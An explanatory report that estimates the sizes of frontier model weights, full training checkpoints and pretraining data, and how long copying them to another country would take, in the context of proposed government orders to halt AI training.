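# How long it takes to copy a frontier AI model, its training state and its data to another country

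## What has to be copied for AI training to continue in another country?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Training one occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months and produces a set of files. When a state orders a training project to halt, its inspectors can switch off the chips inside its borders, but it is harder to stop the files from leaving the country. If the right files reach computers the developer has in another country, the project can continue there.

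Governments have begun to use their powers to halt AI, though so far mostly against finished products. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models. Because the company could not sort its users by nationality, it withdrew both models from everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*). The order concerned access, so Anthropic could obey it without deleting or moving any files. Some other laws also target access. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a survey of halting provisions in forty legal instruments, lists the European Union's power to make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model as a stop on its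 market availability.

Government powers to stop AI training are still only proposals. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out recommendations that include state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The power would apply when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, and legislators can propose bills from 7 December, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The shutdown procedures would include stopping training runs, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. In Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency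 order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill is still in committee and covers systems whose operator earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. A model in its first training run has earned nothing, so the bill does not seem to cover it.

The time a copy takes affects how much notice any such order can give. Suppose the developer has a week to comply or appeal. If copying the files abroad takes two minutes, the state has to assume from the first day that a copy may exist there. If it takes two months, officials can reach the site before most of the data has been copied. Under the California proposal, a shutdown order would stay in force while courts heard the company's challenge, which would remove one source of delay. An error in setting the notice period is also hard to correct afterwards. In *The Closing Window*,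 a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) argues that a developer could delete every copy of a model and still be unable to prove it to another state, partly because ordinary training already spreads many copies across many chips.

### The files that training produces

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Before training, software cuts text into tokens, each about a word or part of one, and replaces every token with its position in a fixed list. During training, the model predicts the next token in a passage, the software measures how wrong the prediction was, and an algorithm shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A training run repeats this step a great many times.

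Kimi K3, a model that anyone may download, has 2.8 trillion parameters and a token list of about 160,000 entries, according to the model card from its developer, Moonshot AI (*Kimi K3*).

The weights are all of a model's parameters, stored as files. Rozenshtein describes them as the numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run their own copy of the model. He considers them the most straightforward fit for export control because they are the technology itself. When a customer uses a model over the internet, the weights stay on the developer's servers.

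The size of the weights depends on the number of parameters and their precision, which is the number of bits used to store each one. A byte is eight bits, so a parameter takes four bytes at 32-bit precision, two at 16-bit and half a byte at 4-bit. Lower precision rounds each number more coarsely, but a model can still work surprisingly well if its developer prepares it for the rounding. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 has 1 trillion parameters and takes up 958.52 GB, or close to one byte per parameter (Willison, 2025, *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*). Kimi K3 has 2.8 times as many parameters but takes up 1.56 TB, only about 1.6 times as much space, or a little over half a byte per parameter (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

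Training needs the optimizer state as well as the weights. The optimizer state is a set of running statistics that the algorithm adjusting the parameters keeps about each one, such as the average size and direction of recent adjustments, so that one odd batch of text does not throw the model off course. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, keeps two extra numbers per parameter, and Muon, which Moonshot AI used for Kimi K2, keeps one. *Tips and tricks for performing large model checkpointing*, a guide from the cloud company Nebius, puts weights and Adam's statistics together at 12 bytes per parameter, compared with 2 bytes for a 16-bit copy that is only for running the model and so needs no optimizer state.

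A full checkpoint is a saved copy of weights and optimizer state from which training can resume. Developers save checkpoints because large runs crash, and a crash loses all the work since the last save. Nebius suggests that a checkpoint every five minutes may be excessive and one every hour reasonable, and it advises keeping several older ones in case a fault has spoiled the latest. A project ordered to halt at an arbitrary moment would therefore normally have a complete and fairly recent checkpoint in storage, and would lose perhaps an hour or so of computation by resuming from it elsewhere.

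The size of the checkpoint depends on the size of the model, not the number of chips in the cluster, as Lockwood points out in his notes on storage for AI training. A developer whose foreign site is a tenth the size of its home site still has to copy the same checkpoint.

Developers divide training into pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model is trained on bulk data, which for leading models amounts to tens of trillions of tokens of text, according to Lockwood. Post-training shapes the model's behaviour and skills. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model is trained to reproduce worked examples. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Post-training therefore uses examples, tasks, and the code that sets up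 and scores the tasks, rather than bulk data.

### Four aims and what each requires

"Continuing" a project abroad can mean several things, and the files differ a good deal between them.

| Aim abroad | Files needed | Files not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the finished model | Weights, in compact precision if the developer has such a version; small configuration files | Optimizer state, all training data |
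| Post-train the model further | Weights; tasks and examples; training and scoring code | Pretraining data, the optimizer state from pretraining |
| Resume an interrupted pretraining run | One full checkpoint; training code and settings; the data that the run has not yet read | Data already read, older checkpoints |
| Start a new pretraining run | Pretraining data; training code | Weights, optimizer state |

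Running the finished model requires copying the least. The public download of Kimi K3, for example, contains little beyond what a user needs to run the model. NVIDIA, which offers the model on its own platform, lists the size of the training data as undisclosed and notes that the model card does not name the pretraining datasets. Someone with the released files can therefore run Kimi K3 but cannot repeat its pretraining. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation) for training but only a few to run. An order that aims to prevent any use of a model therefore has to deal with small sites abroad as well as large ones.

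Further post-training also requires copying the tasks and the code, but not the old optimizer state, because the training builds a new one. It can start from compact weights, but repeated small adjustments work better on more precise numbers, so a developer would probably prefer to copy a higher-precision version, which is several times larger. The concern for governments is that post-training can turn a model that has passed its safety tests into one that would fail them.

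Some proposals would make copied weights less useful on their own. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett et al., 2025) lists several options for limiting the spread of models. Besides ordinary security for the weights, they include models that run only on specific hardware and models that nobody can fine-tune to unlock dangerous capabilities. Copied files of the first kind would be of little use, for running or for post-training, at a site without the required hardware. Files of the second kind would still run, but there would be an obstacle to further post-training. The paper warns that once malicious actors or the public have powerful weights, preventing their use becomes very challenging.

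Resuming an interrupted pretraining run is the most demanding aim and the closest to what people usually mean by continuing to train. The foreign site needs the full checkpoint (including the optimizer state), the rest of the training data, and a cluster large enough to finish the run in a useful time. If the run reads each document only once and is 70% complete, the site needs the remaining 30% of the data and a record of where the run stopped. The developer may also have to rearrange the checkpoint, because a large run splits it among many machines and the foreign cluster may have a different layout. Software can do this, and the checkpoint stays about the same size.

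A new pretraining run needs no weights, so a developer could start one even after a perfectly verified deletion of the model. It would lose the computation already done, which is the main expense for a frontier model, and would need all of the bulk data. It would keep the recipe, meaning the code, the settings and the researchers' knowledge of what worked. The code takes up very little storage compared with everything else in the table. The 2025 paper accordingly lists protecting algorithmic insights as a separate task from protecting weights.

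### From file size to transfer time

Storage makers count in bytes and network operators count in bits per second, so a conversion by eight comes into every estimate:

time in seconds = bytes × 8 ÷ bits per second

A link that carries 100 Gbps, or 100 billion bits per second, can copy a 1 TB file in 80 seconds, because a terabyte is a trillion bytes, or 8 trillion bits. A petabyte (PB) is a thousand terabytes, so it takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. Time rises in proportion to size and falls in proportion to speed, so at 10 Gbps the terabyte would take a little over 13 minutes and the petabyte a little over nine days.

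The speed in the formula has to be the sustained throughput, the average over the whole transfer, which can be well below the link's rated speed. If a 100 Gbps link averages 40 Gbps, the petabyte takes 56 hours. The formula also leaves out work at either end. Nebius says writing a checkpoint from a machine's memory to storage can take minutes or even tens of minutes, which may be longer than the network transfer for a small file. Some software also counts sizes in powers of two. Nebius gives 782 GB for the training checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model, which is 840 GB in decimal units, or 12 bytes per parameter. The sizes below are decimal.

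Five reference loads cover the range from a compact copy of one model to a large store of data.

| Reference load | What it represents | Aim it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| 1.56 TB | Compact weights of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model (Kimi K3 as released) | Running the model |
| 39 TB | Full checkpoint of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model | Resuming pretraining |
| 140 TB | Full checkpoint of a 10-trillion-parameter model | Resuming pretraining |
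| 1 PB | Data archive | Starting a new pretraining run |
| 5 PB | Larger data archive | Starting a new pretraining run |

Only the smallest of these loads is a published file size. The two checkpoint sizes are calculated at 14 bytes per parameter, midway between the 12 that Nebius gives for Adam and the 16 that Lockwood uses as a rule of thumb. The count of 10 trillion parameters is an assumption about a larger model, not a figure any developer has disclosed. The archive sizes are round numbers for collections that include raw web pages, images and other material not yet converted into tokens. Tokenized text is much smaller. Lockwood estimates that leading models train on dozens of terabytes of text, so a project that copies only its prepared text has far less to move than one that copies everything it has collected. The largest load is about 3,200 times the size of the smallest and takes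 that many times as long to copy at the same speed.

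## How large is a frontier model's checkpoint?

A checkpoint's size is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes saved for each one. The bytes per parameter are fairly predictable, because most training software keeps the same few numbers for every parameter. The parameter count is public for open-weight models but mostly unpublished for closed ones, so it accounts for most of the uncertainty about the size of a closed model's checkpoint.

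### Weights on their own

The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up 2 TB at 16-bit precision, 1 TB at 8-bit and 0.5 TB at 4-bit.

Every parameter adds to the file, including those the model seldom uses. The largest recent open models are mixtures of experts, in which most layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters (the experts) and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 has 896 experts in each such layer and uses 16 at a time, so it uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, according to Moonshot AI. The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 32 billion active parameters out of 1 trillion for the older model. *Motif 3* (2026), a report from Motif Technologies, gives 13.2 billion out of 314 billion. A copy must include every expert because the next token may need different ones. Calculating file size from the active count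 instead of the total would give a figure 24 to 31 times too small for these models.

The size of Kimi K3's weights can be calculated closely from the model's published dimensions and number formats. At exactly half a byte per parameter they would take up 1.4 TB, but Willison reported that the release is 1.56 TB. The published dimensions imply that each expert consists of three grids of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, or about 33 million parameters. With 896 experts in each of 92 layers, the experts contain 2.72 trillion parameters. A developer who built a miniature test copy from Moonshot AI's configuration notes that only these expert weights are in the 4-bit format. In that format, every group of 32 numbers shares a one-byte scaling factor, so each parameter takes up 0.53 bytes and the experts take up 1.45 TB. A summary of Moonshot AI's technical report gives the exact total as 2.78 trillion parameters,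 which leaves about 57 billion outside the experts. At 16-bit precision these add 0.11 TB, for a total of 1.56 TB.

A project that had to stop in the middle of pretraining would not have such a compact file. Moonshot AI prepared Kimi K3 for 4-bit storage only from supervised fine-tuning onward, using quantization-aware training, which trains the model with rounded weights so that rounding reduces its quality less. A developer could still round the weights to 4 bits before that stage, but the model would probably lose more quality. At 16-bit precision, Kimi K3 would take up 5.6 TB.

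### What training adds

Training on 16-bit numbers is fast, but the updates are too small for that format. The 16-bit format that most developers use for training can represent 1 and about 1.008 but nothing between them. If a training step should move a parameter from 1 to 1.0001, rounding puts it back at 1, and the same can happen at later steps. The software therefore also keeps a 32-bit master copy of every parameter, which can record changes of about one ten-millionth to a value near 1. It applies each update to the master copy, then rounds the result to make a new 16-bit working copy.

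The optimizer state comes on top of this. At each step the training software calculates a gradient g for each parameter, a number that gives the direction and strength of the change that would reduce the error. Adam does not apply the gradient directly. It keeps two running averages, m and v, and uses them to update the parameter w. Leaving out a small correction for the earliest steps, the rule is:

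m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

The first average, m, smooths out the direction of recent gradients. The second, v, tracks how large they have been, and dividing by its square root gives parameters steps of similar size whether their gradients are small or large. The constants β₁ and β₂ (often 0.9 and 0.999) set how quickly old gradients fade from the averages, η sets the overall step size, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Both averages depend on many past steps and cannot be recomputed from the weights alone, so the checkpoint has to include them, normally at 32-bit precision.

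Muon, which has become common in large open models, keeps only the first average. It calculates the scale of each step from that average using a few rounds of matrix multiplication, known as Newton–Schulz iterations, which even out the update so that a few strong directions do not dominate it. The software applies the result immediately and does not need to save it.

| Bytes saved per parameter | Adam | Muon |
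|---|---|---|
| Master copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 4 |
| Running average of gradients, 32-bit | 4 | 4 |
| Running average of squared gradients, 32-bit | 4 | none |
| Working copy of the weights, 16-bit | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 14 | 10 |
| Total without the working copy | 12 | 8 |

*TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a system for saving checkpoints, reaches 14 bytes per parameter for Adam by the same addition. *LLMTailor* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a checkpoint is at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model, which is equivalent to at least 14 bytes per parameter.

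Other sources give 12 or 16 bytes per parameter. Nebius's figure of 12 leaves out the working copy listed in the table, which is reasonable because anyone can recreate it by rounding the master copy. Lockwood's rule of thumb of 16 is harder to explain, but it may come from estimates of the memory used during training. The chips then hold the master copy, Adam's two averages and the current gradients, which *Motif 3* lists among the values kept at 32-bit precision. Together, these four numbers take 16 bytes. A checkpoint saved between two steps does not need the gradients, because the next step calculates new ones.

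The 10-byte figure for Muon is approximate because developers rarely use Muon for everything. Motif Technologies uses AdamW, a close variant of Adam, for some small parameters and for the two tables that convert tokens into numbers and back. The tables each hold 4,096 numbers per token for about 220,000 tokens, so together they contain around 1.8 billion parameters, or 0.6% of the model. AdamW's second average for the tables adds about 0.02 bytes per parameter across the whole model. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a similar division, with Muon for most large matrices and AdamW for the router. The estimate of 10 bytes per parameter is close enough for both models.

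Training at lower precision has not made checkpoints smaller so far. Motif Technologies uses 8-bit numbers to compute its model's experts, but still stores the master copy of the weights and Muon's average at 32 bits. Together these take 8 bytes per parameter, so its 314-billion-parameter model needs 2.5 TB to resume training, or 3.1 TB with a 16-bit copy of the weights.

Moonshot AI says it trained Kimi K3 with Per-Head Muon, a version of the Muon optimizer that handles each part of the model's attention layers separately. This should not change how many numbers the optimizer stores. The company's announcement does not give the precision of the master copy or the optimizer state. If both are 32-bit, as they are at Motif Technologies, a full checkpoint is about 28 TB, or 22 TB without the working copy. If Moonshot AI stored the optimizer state at 16 bits, each figure would fall by 5.6 TB.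 The 39 TB reference load assumes a model of this size trained with Adam, so it is an upper estimate for Kimi K3 and a fair one for another model of the same size whose optimizer is not public.

### Models of unpublished size

*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) calls Kimi K3 the largest open-weight release as of the paper's latest revision. It also mentions another flagship model with 2.4 trillion parameters, which its developer previewed on 19 July 2026. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA tested its training software on an internal model with 2 trillion parameters, spread over 12,288 of its GB300 chips. Several developers were therefore working at 2 to 3 trillion parameters in 2026. The leading closed models could be larger, but their developers mostly do not disclose their sizes.

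A model's size is hard to infer from its abilities. Moonshot AI acknowledges that Kimi K3 trails the strongest closed models of its time, Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, but those models may have had better data, more post-training or more computation rather than more parameters. Moonshot AI also claims that changes to the architecture, training methods and data made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as Kimi K2. If efficiency can change that much within a year, models with the same test score could have very different parameter counts.

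The highest public parameter counts come from Elon Musk, the head of xAI, who spoke of a 6-trillion-parameter model in 2025 and a 10-trillion-parameter one in 2026. Outsiders cannot inspect these models to check his claims, so 10 trillion is an assumption here. Existing hardware has enough memory to train a model that large. Each GB300 chip has roughly 280 GB of fast memory, so the 12,288 chips in NVIDIA's test have about 3.4 PB in total. The training state of a 10-trillion-parameter model, 140 TB with Adam, would take up about 4% of that. Cost and training time are more likely than memory to limit a model's size.

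| Parameters | Weights, compact | Weights, 16-bit | Full checkpoint, Muon | Full checkpoint, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion | 1.1 TB | 4 TB | 20 TB | 28 TB |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 1.56 TB | 5.6 TB | 28 TB | 39 TB |
| 6 trillion | 3.4 TB | 12 TB | 60 TB | 84 TB |
| 10 trillion | 5.6 TB | 20 TB | 100 TB | 140 TB |

The compact column uses Kimi K3's ratio of 0.56 bytes per parameter for every model. Based on the other columns, the full checkpoint of a closed frontier model is somewhere between 20 and 140 TB, unless the model is larger than any Musk has described. Even 140 TB is small compared with a petabyte of archived data.

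An official estimating how soon a copy could be complete should use the lower figure for a given model, because assuming Adam for a project that uses Muon overstates the checkpoint's size, and so the copying time, by 40%. A developer making sure it has enough storage abroad would use the higher figure.

### What storage systems record

Nearly all published file sizes are for finished weights, so evidence on full checkpoints has to come from the systems that store them. The largest survey, *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training* (Lockwood, 2025), is from VAST Data, which sells storage to AI data centers. It covers more than 85,000 checkpoints from 40 training runs on 18 clusters at cloud providers. Each run used more than 1,024 GPUs, and the models ranged from an estimated 45 billion parameters to over 1 trillion.

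The checkpoints reached shared storage at 50 to 200 GB per second, with no clear relation between speed and model size. In one run, which Lockwood estimates at 800 billion parameters, a checkpoint was saved every 40 minutes and typically took 3.6 minutes to write, or 9% of the time between saves. In almost all the runs, writing typically took under 10% of that time.

Such modest speeds are enough because the developers save each checkpoint in two stages. Each machine first writes its part to its own drives, which is quick, and training continues while the parts move to shared storage in the background. Most crashes involve a single chip or a network link and leave the machine's own drives intact, so training can usually restart from the local parts. The copy in shared storage is needed when a whole machine is lost, which accounted for only 5% of failures in one large run at Meta that Lockwood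 cites.

The survey can't be used to check the figure of 14 bytes per parameter, because it assumes that figure. VAST can see files being written but not the model behind them, so Lockwood grouped the files into runs, estimated the size of a typical checkpoint in each, and divided by 14 to get the parameter count. The typical checkpoint in the 800-billion-parameter run must therefore have been about 11 TB. If that developer used Muon, the model would have about 1.1 trillion parameters. Lockwood gives an uncertainty of about 15% on the sizes, which covers the range from 12 to 16 bytes per parameter but not Muon's 10.

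His conclusions about speed do not depend on the parameter counts, because file sizes and transfer times were measured directly. VAST has a commercial interest in the subject, though its main finding, that training needs less storage speed than customers might suppose, does not obviously help it sell faster storage. The sample is a more serious limitation. It covers VAST's customers at cloud providers and includes few models above a trillion parameters, so applying the results to a 10-trillion-parameter model is an extrapolation.

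That extrapolation gives a rough idea of how recent the copy in shared storage would be. Lockwood calculates the write speed a developer needs by dividing the size of the checkpoint by the time the developer is willing to spend writing it, which he sets at 10% of the interval between saves. A 405-billion-parameter model that saves every 15 minutes would have to write 5.7 TB in 90 seconds, or 63 GB per second. A 10-trillion-parameter model on the same schedule would need about 1.6 TB per second, several times the fastest rate in the survey. Writing its 140 TB would take 12 minutes at 200 GB per second and 47 minutes at 50 GB per second, so a developer who kept to the 10% rule would save to shared storage only every two to eight hours. A project that resumed abroad from that copy could lose several hours of training, compared with the hour or so that is typical when saves are more frequent.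 That is still a minor loss for a run that lasts months.

### How far a checkpoint compresses

Researchers have reported some very large compression ratios for checkpoints, but most do not apply to a single copy sent somewhere new. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *BITSNAP* that their method makes weights 16 times smaller and halves the optimizer state.

The first figure depends on having an earlier checkpoint, and a site abroad without one needs the whole set of weights. The method stores one complete set of weights as a base. For each later checkpoint, it stores one bit per parameter to mark whether the value has changed, plus the new 16-bit value for each one that has. If 15% of the values have changed, which is what Peng and colleagues saw between two consecutive steps of a small model, each parameter takes on average an eighth of a byte for the mark and 0.3 bytes for new values.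 That is 0.425 bytes instead of 2, or nearly five times smaller. If almost nothing has changed, only the marks remain and the ratio reaches 16, so the headline figure is the most the method could achieve. If more than about 94% of the values have changed, the method saves nothing.

The second figure does apply to a single copy. Peng and colleagues group the optimizer's values into clusters of similar size and store each value as one of 256 levels within its cluster, which halves the space with little loss of precision. Doing this only to Adam's two averages would reduce the checkpoint from 14 bytes per parameter to 10, and also leaving out the working copy would reduce it to 8. For a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, the checkpoint would shrink from 39 TB to 28 or 22 TB. With Muon, which has one average, the same two savings would reduce Kimi K3's checkpoint from an estimated 28 TB to about 17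 TB.

Compression that loses no information saves less space, because it relies on patterns and the last digits of trained weights look close to random. Peng and colleagues cite a saving of up to 21.9% on GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. If that held for a full checkpoint, 39 TB would become about 31 TB.

At the other extreme, Peng and colleagues mention a method claimed to reach a compression ratio of up to 70, but they warn that training restarted from such a checkpoint can suffer a sudden jump in error that takes hundreds or thousands of steps to repair. They also describe a gentler method that rounds the optimizer's values to 8 bits, making the checkpoint nearly 75% smaller. Leaving out the optimizer state would save even more, but training would suffer somewhat when it resumed.

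A developer in a hurry might skip compression. Compressing and decompressing tens of terabytes takes processing time, and the published tests used models far smaller than a trillion parameters, so the method may be untested at this size. For planning, it seems reasonable to assume that a developer could halve the amount of data to send with some preparation, and that a cautious one would send it uncompressed.

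### Why one checkpoint is enough

A long run leaves behind far more data than its final checkpoint. The runs in the VAST survey saved an average of about 2,100 checkpoints. If the developer of the model with the 11 TB checkpoint had kept that many, the checkpoints would take up about 24 PB, nearly five times the largest reference load. Interruptions are frequent enough to justify saving this often. Han and colleagues cite 466 in 54 days of training for Meta's Llama 3, 419 of them unexpected.

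Training resumes from the most recent checkpoint in which every machine's part comes from the same training step. It does not need earlier checkpoints, because the two averages in the optimizer state already summarise the earlier steps.

Some systems spread the latest state over several files, all of which have to be copied. Han and colleagues' system saves a full checkpoint at intervals and only the changes in between, so recovering the latest state requires the last full checkpoint and all the changes saved since. A developer could also skip the changes and restart from the full checkpoint, repeating a little work.

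Sun and colleagues tried saving only some of a model's layers each time and assembling a complete checkpoint from two or more partial ones. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, this reduced the total size of a training run's checkpoints by a factor of 4.3. In a simpler test, saving alternate halves of the model cut the total from about 1,800 GB to 900 GB. Training that resumed from an assembled checkpoint ended with the same error as the original run. This method shrinks the archive of checkpoints, but a site abroad would still need every layer, so the data to be copied would still be the size of one full checkpoint.

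A developer who follows Nebius's advice to keep older checkpoints might still send a second checkpoint. With Adam, the two would total 78 TB for a 2.8-trillion-parameter model and 280 TB for a 10-trillion-parameter one.

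## How large are the training data?

A frontier model's training text takes up tens of terabytes, in the same range as a checkpoint. The raw web pages that the text is extracted from, along with images, audio and especially video, bring the total to petabytes.

### Tokenized text

The size of tokenized text is the number of tokens multiplied by the bytes needed to store each one's position in the model's list of tokens, or vocabulary. Two bytes can represent 65,536 positions, enough for a small vocabulary. *MoRE* (2026), a paper on mixture-of-experts models, used a vocabulary of 50,257 entries, so its 40 billion training tokens fit in a file of two-byte numbers of about 80 GB.

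The vocabularies of most large recent models are too long for this. Kimi K2's has about 160,000 entries, so each position needs 18 bits. Three bytes (24 bits) would do, but processors work most easily with numbers of two, four or eight bytes, and training software commonly uses four. Moonshot AI pretrained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and general knowledge, according to *Kimi K2*, which gives:

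15.5 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 46.5 TB

15.5 trillion tokens × 4 bytes = 62 TB

A full checkpoint of the same model, at Muon's 10 bytes per parameter, would be about 10 TB. For a model of this size, the training text is larger than the checkpoint.

Other developers have published token counts in the same range. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on two Japanese open models, gives 10.5 trillion tokens for each, and *Motif 3* gives 12.5 trillion. The Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi reports two figures in *K2-Horizon* (2026): 15.1 trillion for its largest model and 22 trillion for four smaller ones. (The institute's K2 models have no connection with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.)

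| Model | Pretraining tokens | Size at 3 bytes | Size at 4 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-4, 8.6 and 32 billion parameters | 10.5 trillion | 32 TB | 42 TB |
| Motif 3, 314 billion parameters | 12.5 trillion | 38 TB | 50 TB |
| K2-Horizon, 375 billion parameters | 15.1 trillion | 45 TB | 60 TB |
| Kimi K2, 1 trillion parameters | 15.5 trillion | 47 TB | 62 TB |
| K2-Horizon, 3.7 to 36 billion parameters | 22 trillion | 66 TB | 88 TB |

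The amount of training text does not grow in proportion to the model's size, as a checkpoint does. The institute's largest model was trained on less text than models a hundredth of its size, and the two Japanese models were trained on the same amount. A closed model with ten times Kimi K2's parameters would not necessarily have been trained on ten times as much text. Even the text for a run of 60 trillion tokens, nearly three times the largest count in the table, would take up only 180 to 240 TB.

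Token counts from different developers are only roughly comparable. Motif Technologies built its vocabulary so that one token can cover several words, and it estimates that the same text would take more than 15 trillion tokens under any other vocabulary it tested.

A run can also read the same text more than once, in which case the stored data is smaller than the token count suggests. But Moonshot AI found that rephrasing text can work better than repeating it. It trained an early version of Kimi K2 on encyclopedia text and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model scored 23.8% after reading the original text ten times and 28.9% after reading ten rephrased versions once each. Ten versions take up about ten times as much space as one, but Moonshot AI rephrased its large collections at most twice, so the effect on Kimi K2's storage was probably modest.

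### Compressed text

Compressed text can take up less space than token numbers. *K2-V2* (2025), the institute's report on its previous model, describes a web collection of 3.5 trillion words that occupies 9.4 TB, or 2.7 bytes per word. An English word and the space after it average about six bytes, so the files must be compressed. At 1.3 tokens per word, a common rule of thumb, that is about 2 bytes per token. The mathematics collection in the K2-Horizon release is even denser, storing about 3.3 trillion tokens in 4.46 TB, or 1.3 bytes per token. At these two rates, Kimi K2's text would take up 21 to 32 TB, roughly half the size of its token files. The receiving site would have to unpack the text and convert it into tokens, which ordinary processors can do in parallel.

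The K2-Horizon release is one of the fullest inventories any developer has published. Its five datasets total 21.6 TB: 8.37 TB of text showing planning and other reasoning, 5.29 TB of web text, 4.46 TB of mathematics, 3.28 TB of code and 0.16 TB of instruction-following examples. The list does not seem to include the existing public collections that the institute also used, such as text in 17 languages, so the full training set must have been somewhat larger.

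Ghadban's *Solving the Checkpoint Bottleneck*, a blog post from the storage company DDN, estimates that the tokenized data for a GPT-4-scale run takes up 5 to 10 TB compressed, and the raw data and its metadata 50 to 100 TB. He assumes 10 to 20 trillion tokens, which implies half a byte per token, well below either rate in the institute's files. His figure for a checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model, 2 to 4 TB, is also too small to hold the optimizer state at normal precision. Ghadban says the model's specifications are inferred from open literature and expert consensus. His estimates are probably too low, although a company that sells storage has more reason to overestimate.

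### The part a run has not yet read

If Moonshot AI had stopped pretraining Kimi K2 at 70% and finished it abroad, it would have needed to copy only the last 30% of the tokens, or 14 to 19 TB. The checkpoint would have brought the total to about 25 to 30 TB.

This part is easy to separate from the rest if the developer fixed the reading order in advance. The institute did so by shuffling its whole collection before training. Its software assigned every document at random to one of many temporary files, then shuffled each file in memory and wrote out the final ones. The process starts from fixed random seeds, so the same input and settings always produce the same order. Someone who knows where the run stopped can therefore tell which files it has not reached.

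The division is less clear when the mixture changes during the run. Motif Technologies continuously adjusted the proportions of its sources during training, so the amount left unread differed by source. A developer doing this would probably copy more data than the rest of the run needs, to allow for later changes.

Some developers prepare new data while training continues. LLM-jp-4's developers trained on one mixture for 6.3 trillion tokens, then on a revised one with more mathematics and code for another 4.2 trillion. The institute also updated the mixture partway through its largest run. A project forced to stop during the first phase might not have finished preparing the data for the second, and would then need some of its source material abroad as well as the finished files.

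### Raw web pages

Most training text starts as web pages, which are much larger than the text on them. The clearest public measure comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies a sample of the web about once a month and publishes the result. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.14 billion pages collected in two weeks. Common Crawl counts storage in powers of two. In decimal units, the pages take up 396 TB, or 93 TB compressed. The plain text that Common Crawl extracts from them takes up 6.4 TB compressed. After compression, an average page is 44 KB and its text is 3 KB.

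Other crawls in 2026 were similar in size. Common Crawl's *February 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 87 TB of raw files, and its *May 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 95 TB. Twelve such crawls would take up 1.0 to 1.1 PB, and their extracted text about 77 TB. Common Crawl says its whole archive, which goes back to 2008, is more than 10 PB.

Filtering greatly reduces this material. To train its Olmo 3 models, the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Seattle, started with the text extracted from 104 crawls, which *Olmo 3* (2025) puts at 252.6 billion documents. The first filter removed pages with banned words in their web addresses, about 1% of the total. The next rules dropped documents that were very short, very long, full of symbols or highly repetitive, and a classifier then kept only those it rated as English.

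For K2-V2, the Abu Dhabi institute started from 99 raw crawls and extracted the text itself. It applied similar filters and removed personal information and duplicates, which left the 6.4 billion documents that take up 9.4 TB. The two projects used different rules, but their figures suggest that about one document in forty survives. Duplicates must account for some of the loss, since two-thirds of the pages in the August 2026 crawl came from addresses that Common Crawl had visited before. If the raw crawls averaged 80 TB each, they totaled about 8 PB, and the finished text was about a thousandth of that.

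A developer might still keep the raw pages so that it can reprocess them with better extraction software or different filters. Researchers also disagree about how much filtering helps. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) describes training small models on samples of unfiltered web text and on filtered versions of the same samples. Given enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did better when trained on the unfiltered text than on any of the five filtered versions. The samples contained at most 10 billion tokens, so the result may not hold for a frontier run that uses a thousand times more. If it did, developers would want to keep far more text. The unfiltered pool the samples came from has 240 trillion tokens, which is 0.5 PB at two bytes per token and 1 PB at four.

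Private collections can be larger than Common Crawl's public one. Bright Data, a company that sells web data, claims to have a 115 PB archive of about 800 billion pages and to add 11.9 billion pages a week, which would be about 1.7 PB at the same average page size. Bright Data published its figures in a comparison meant to win customers from Common Crawl, and they don't show what any AI developer keeps.

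### Images, audio and video

A text token takes up a few bytes, but a visual token can correspond to hundreds of bytes of image data. A one-megapixel photograph is roughly 300 KB as a compressed file. If each token covers a square of 28 by 28 pixels, about the area that several recent models use, the photograph becomes about 1,280 tokens, or about 235 bytes of image data per token. Training software usually reads the image files themselves, because the part of the model that turns pictures into tokens may still be in training.

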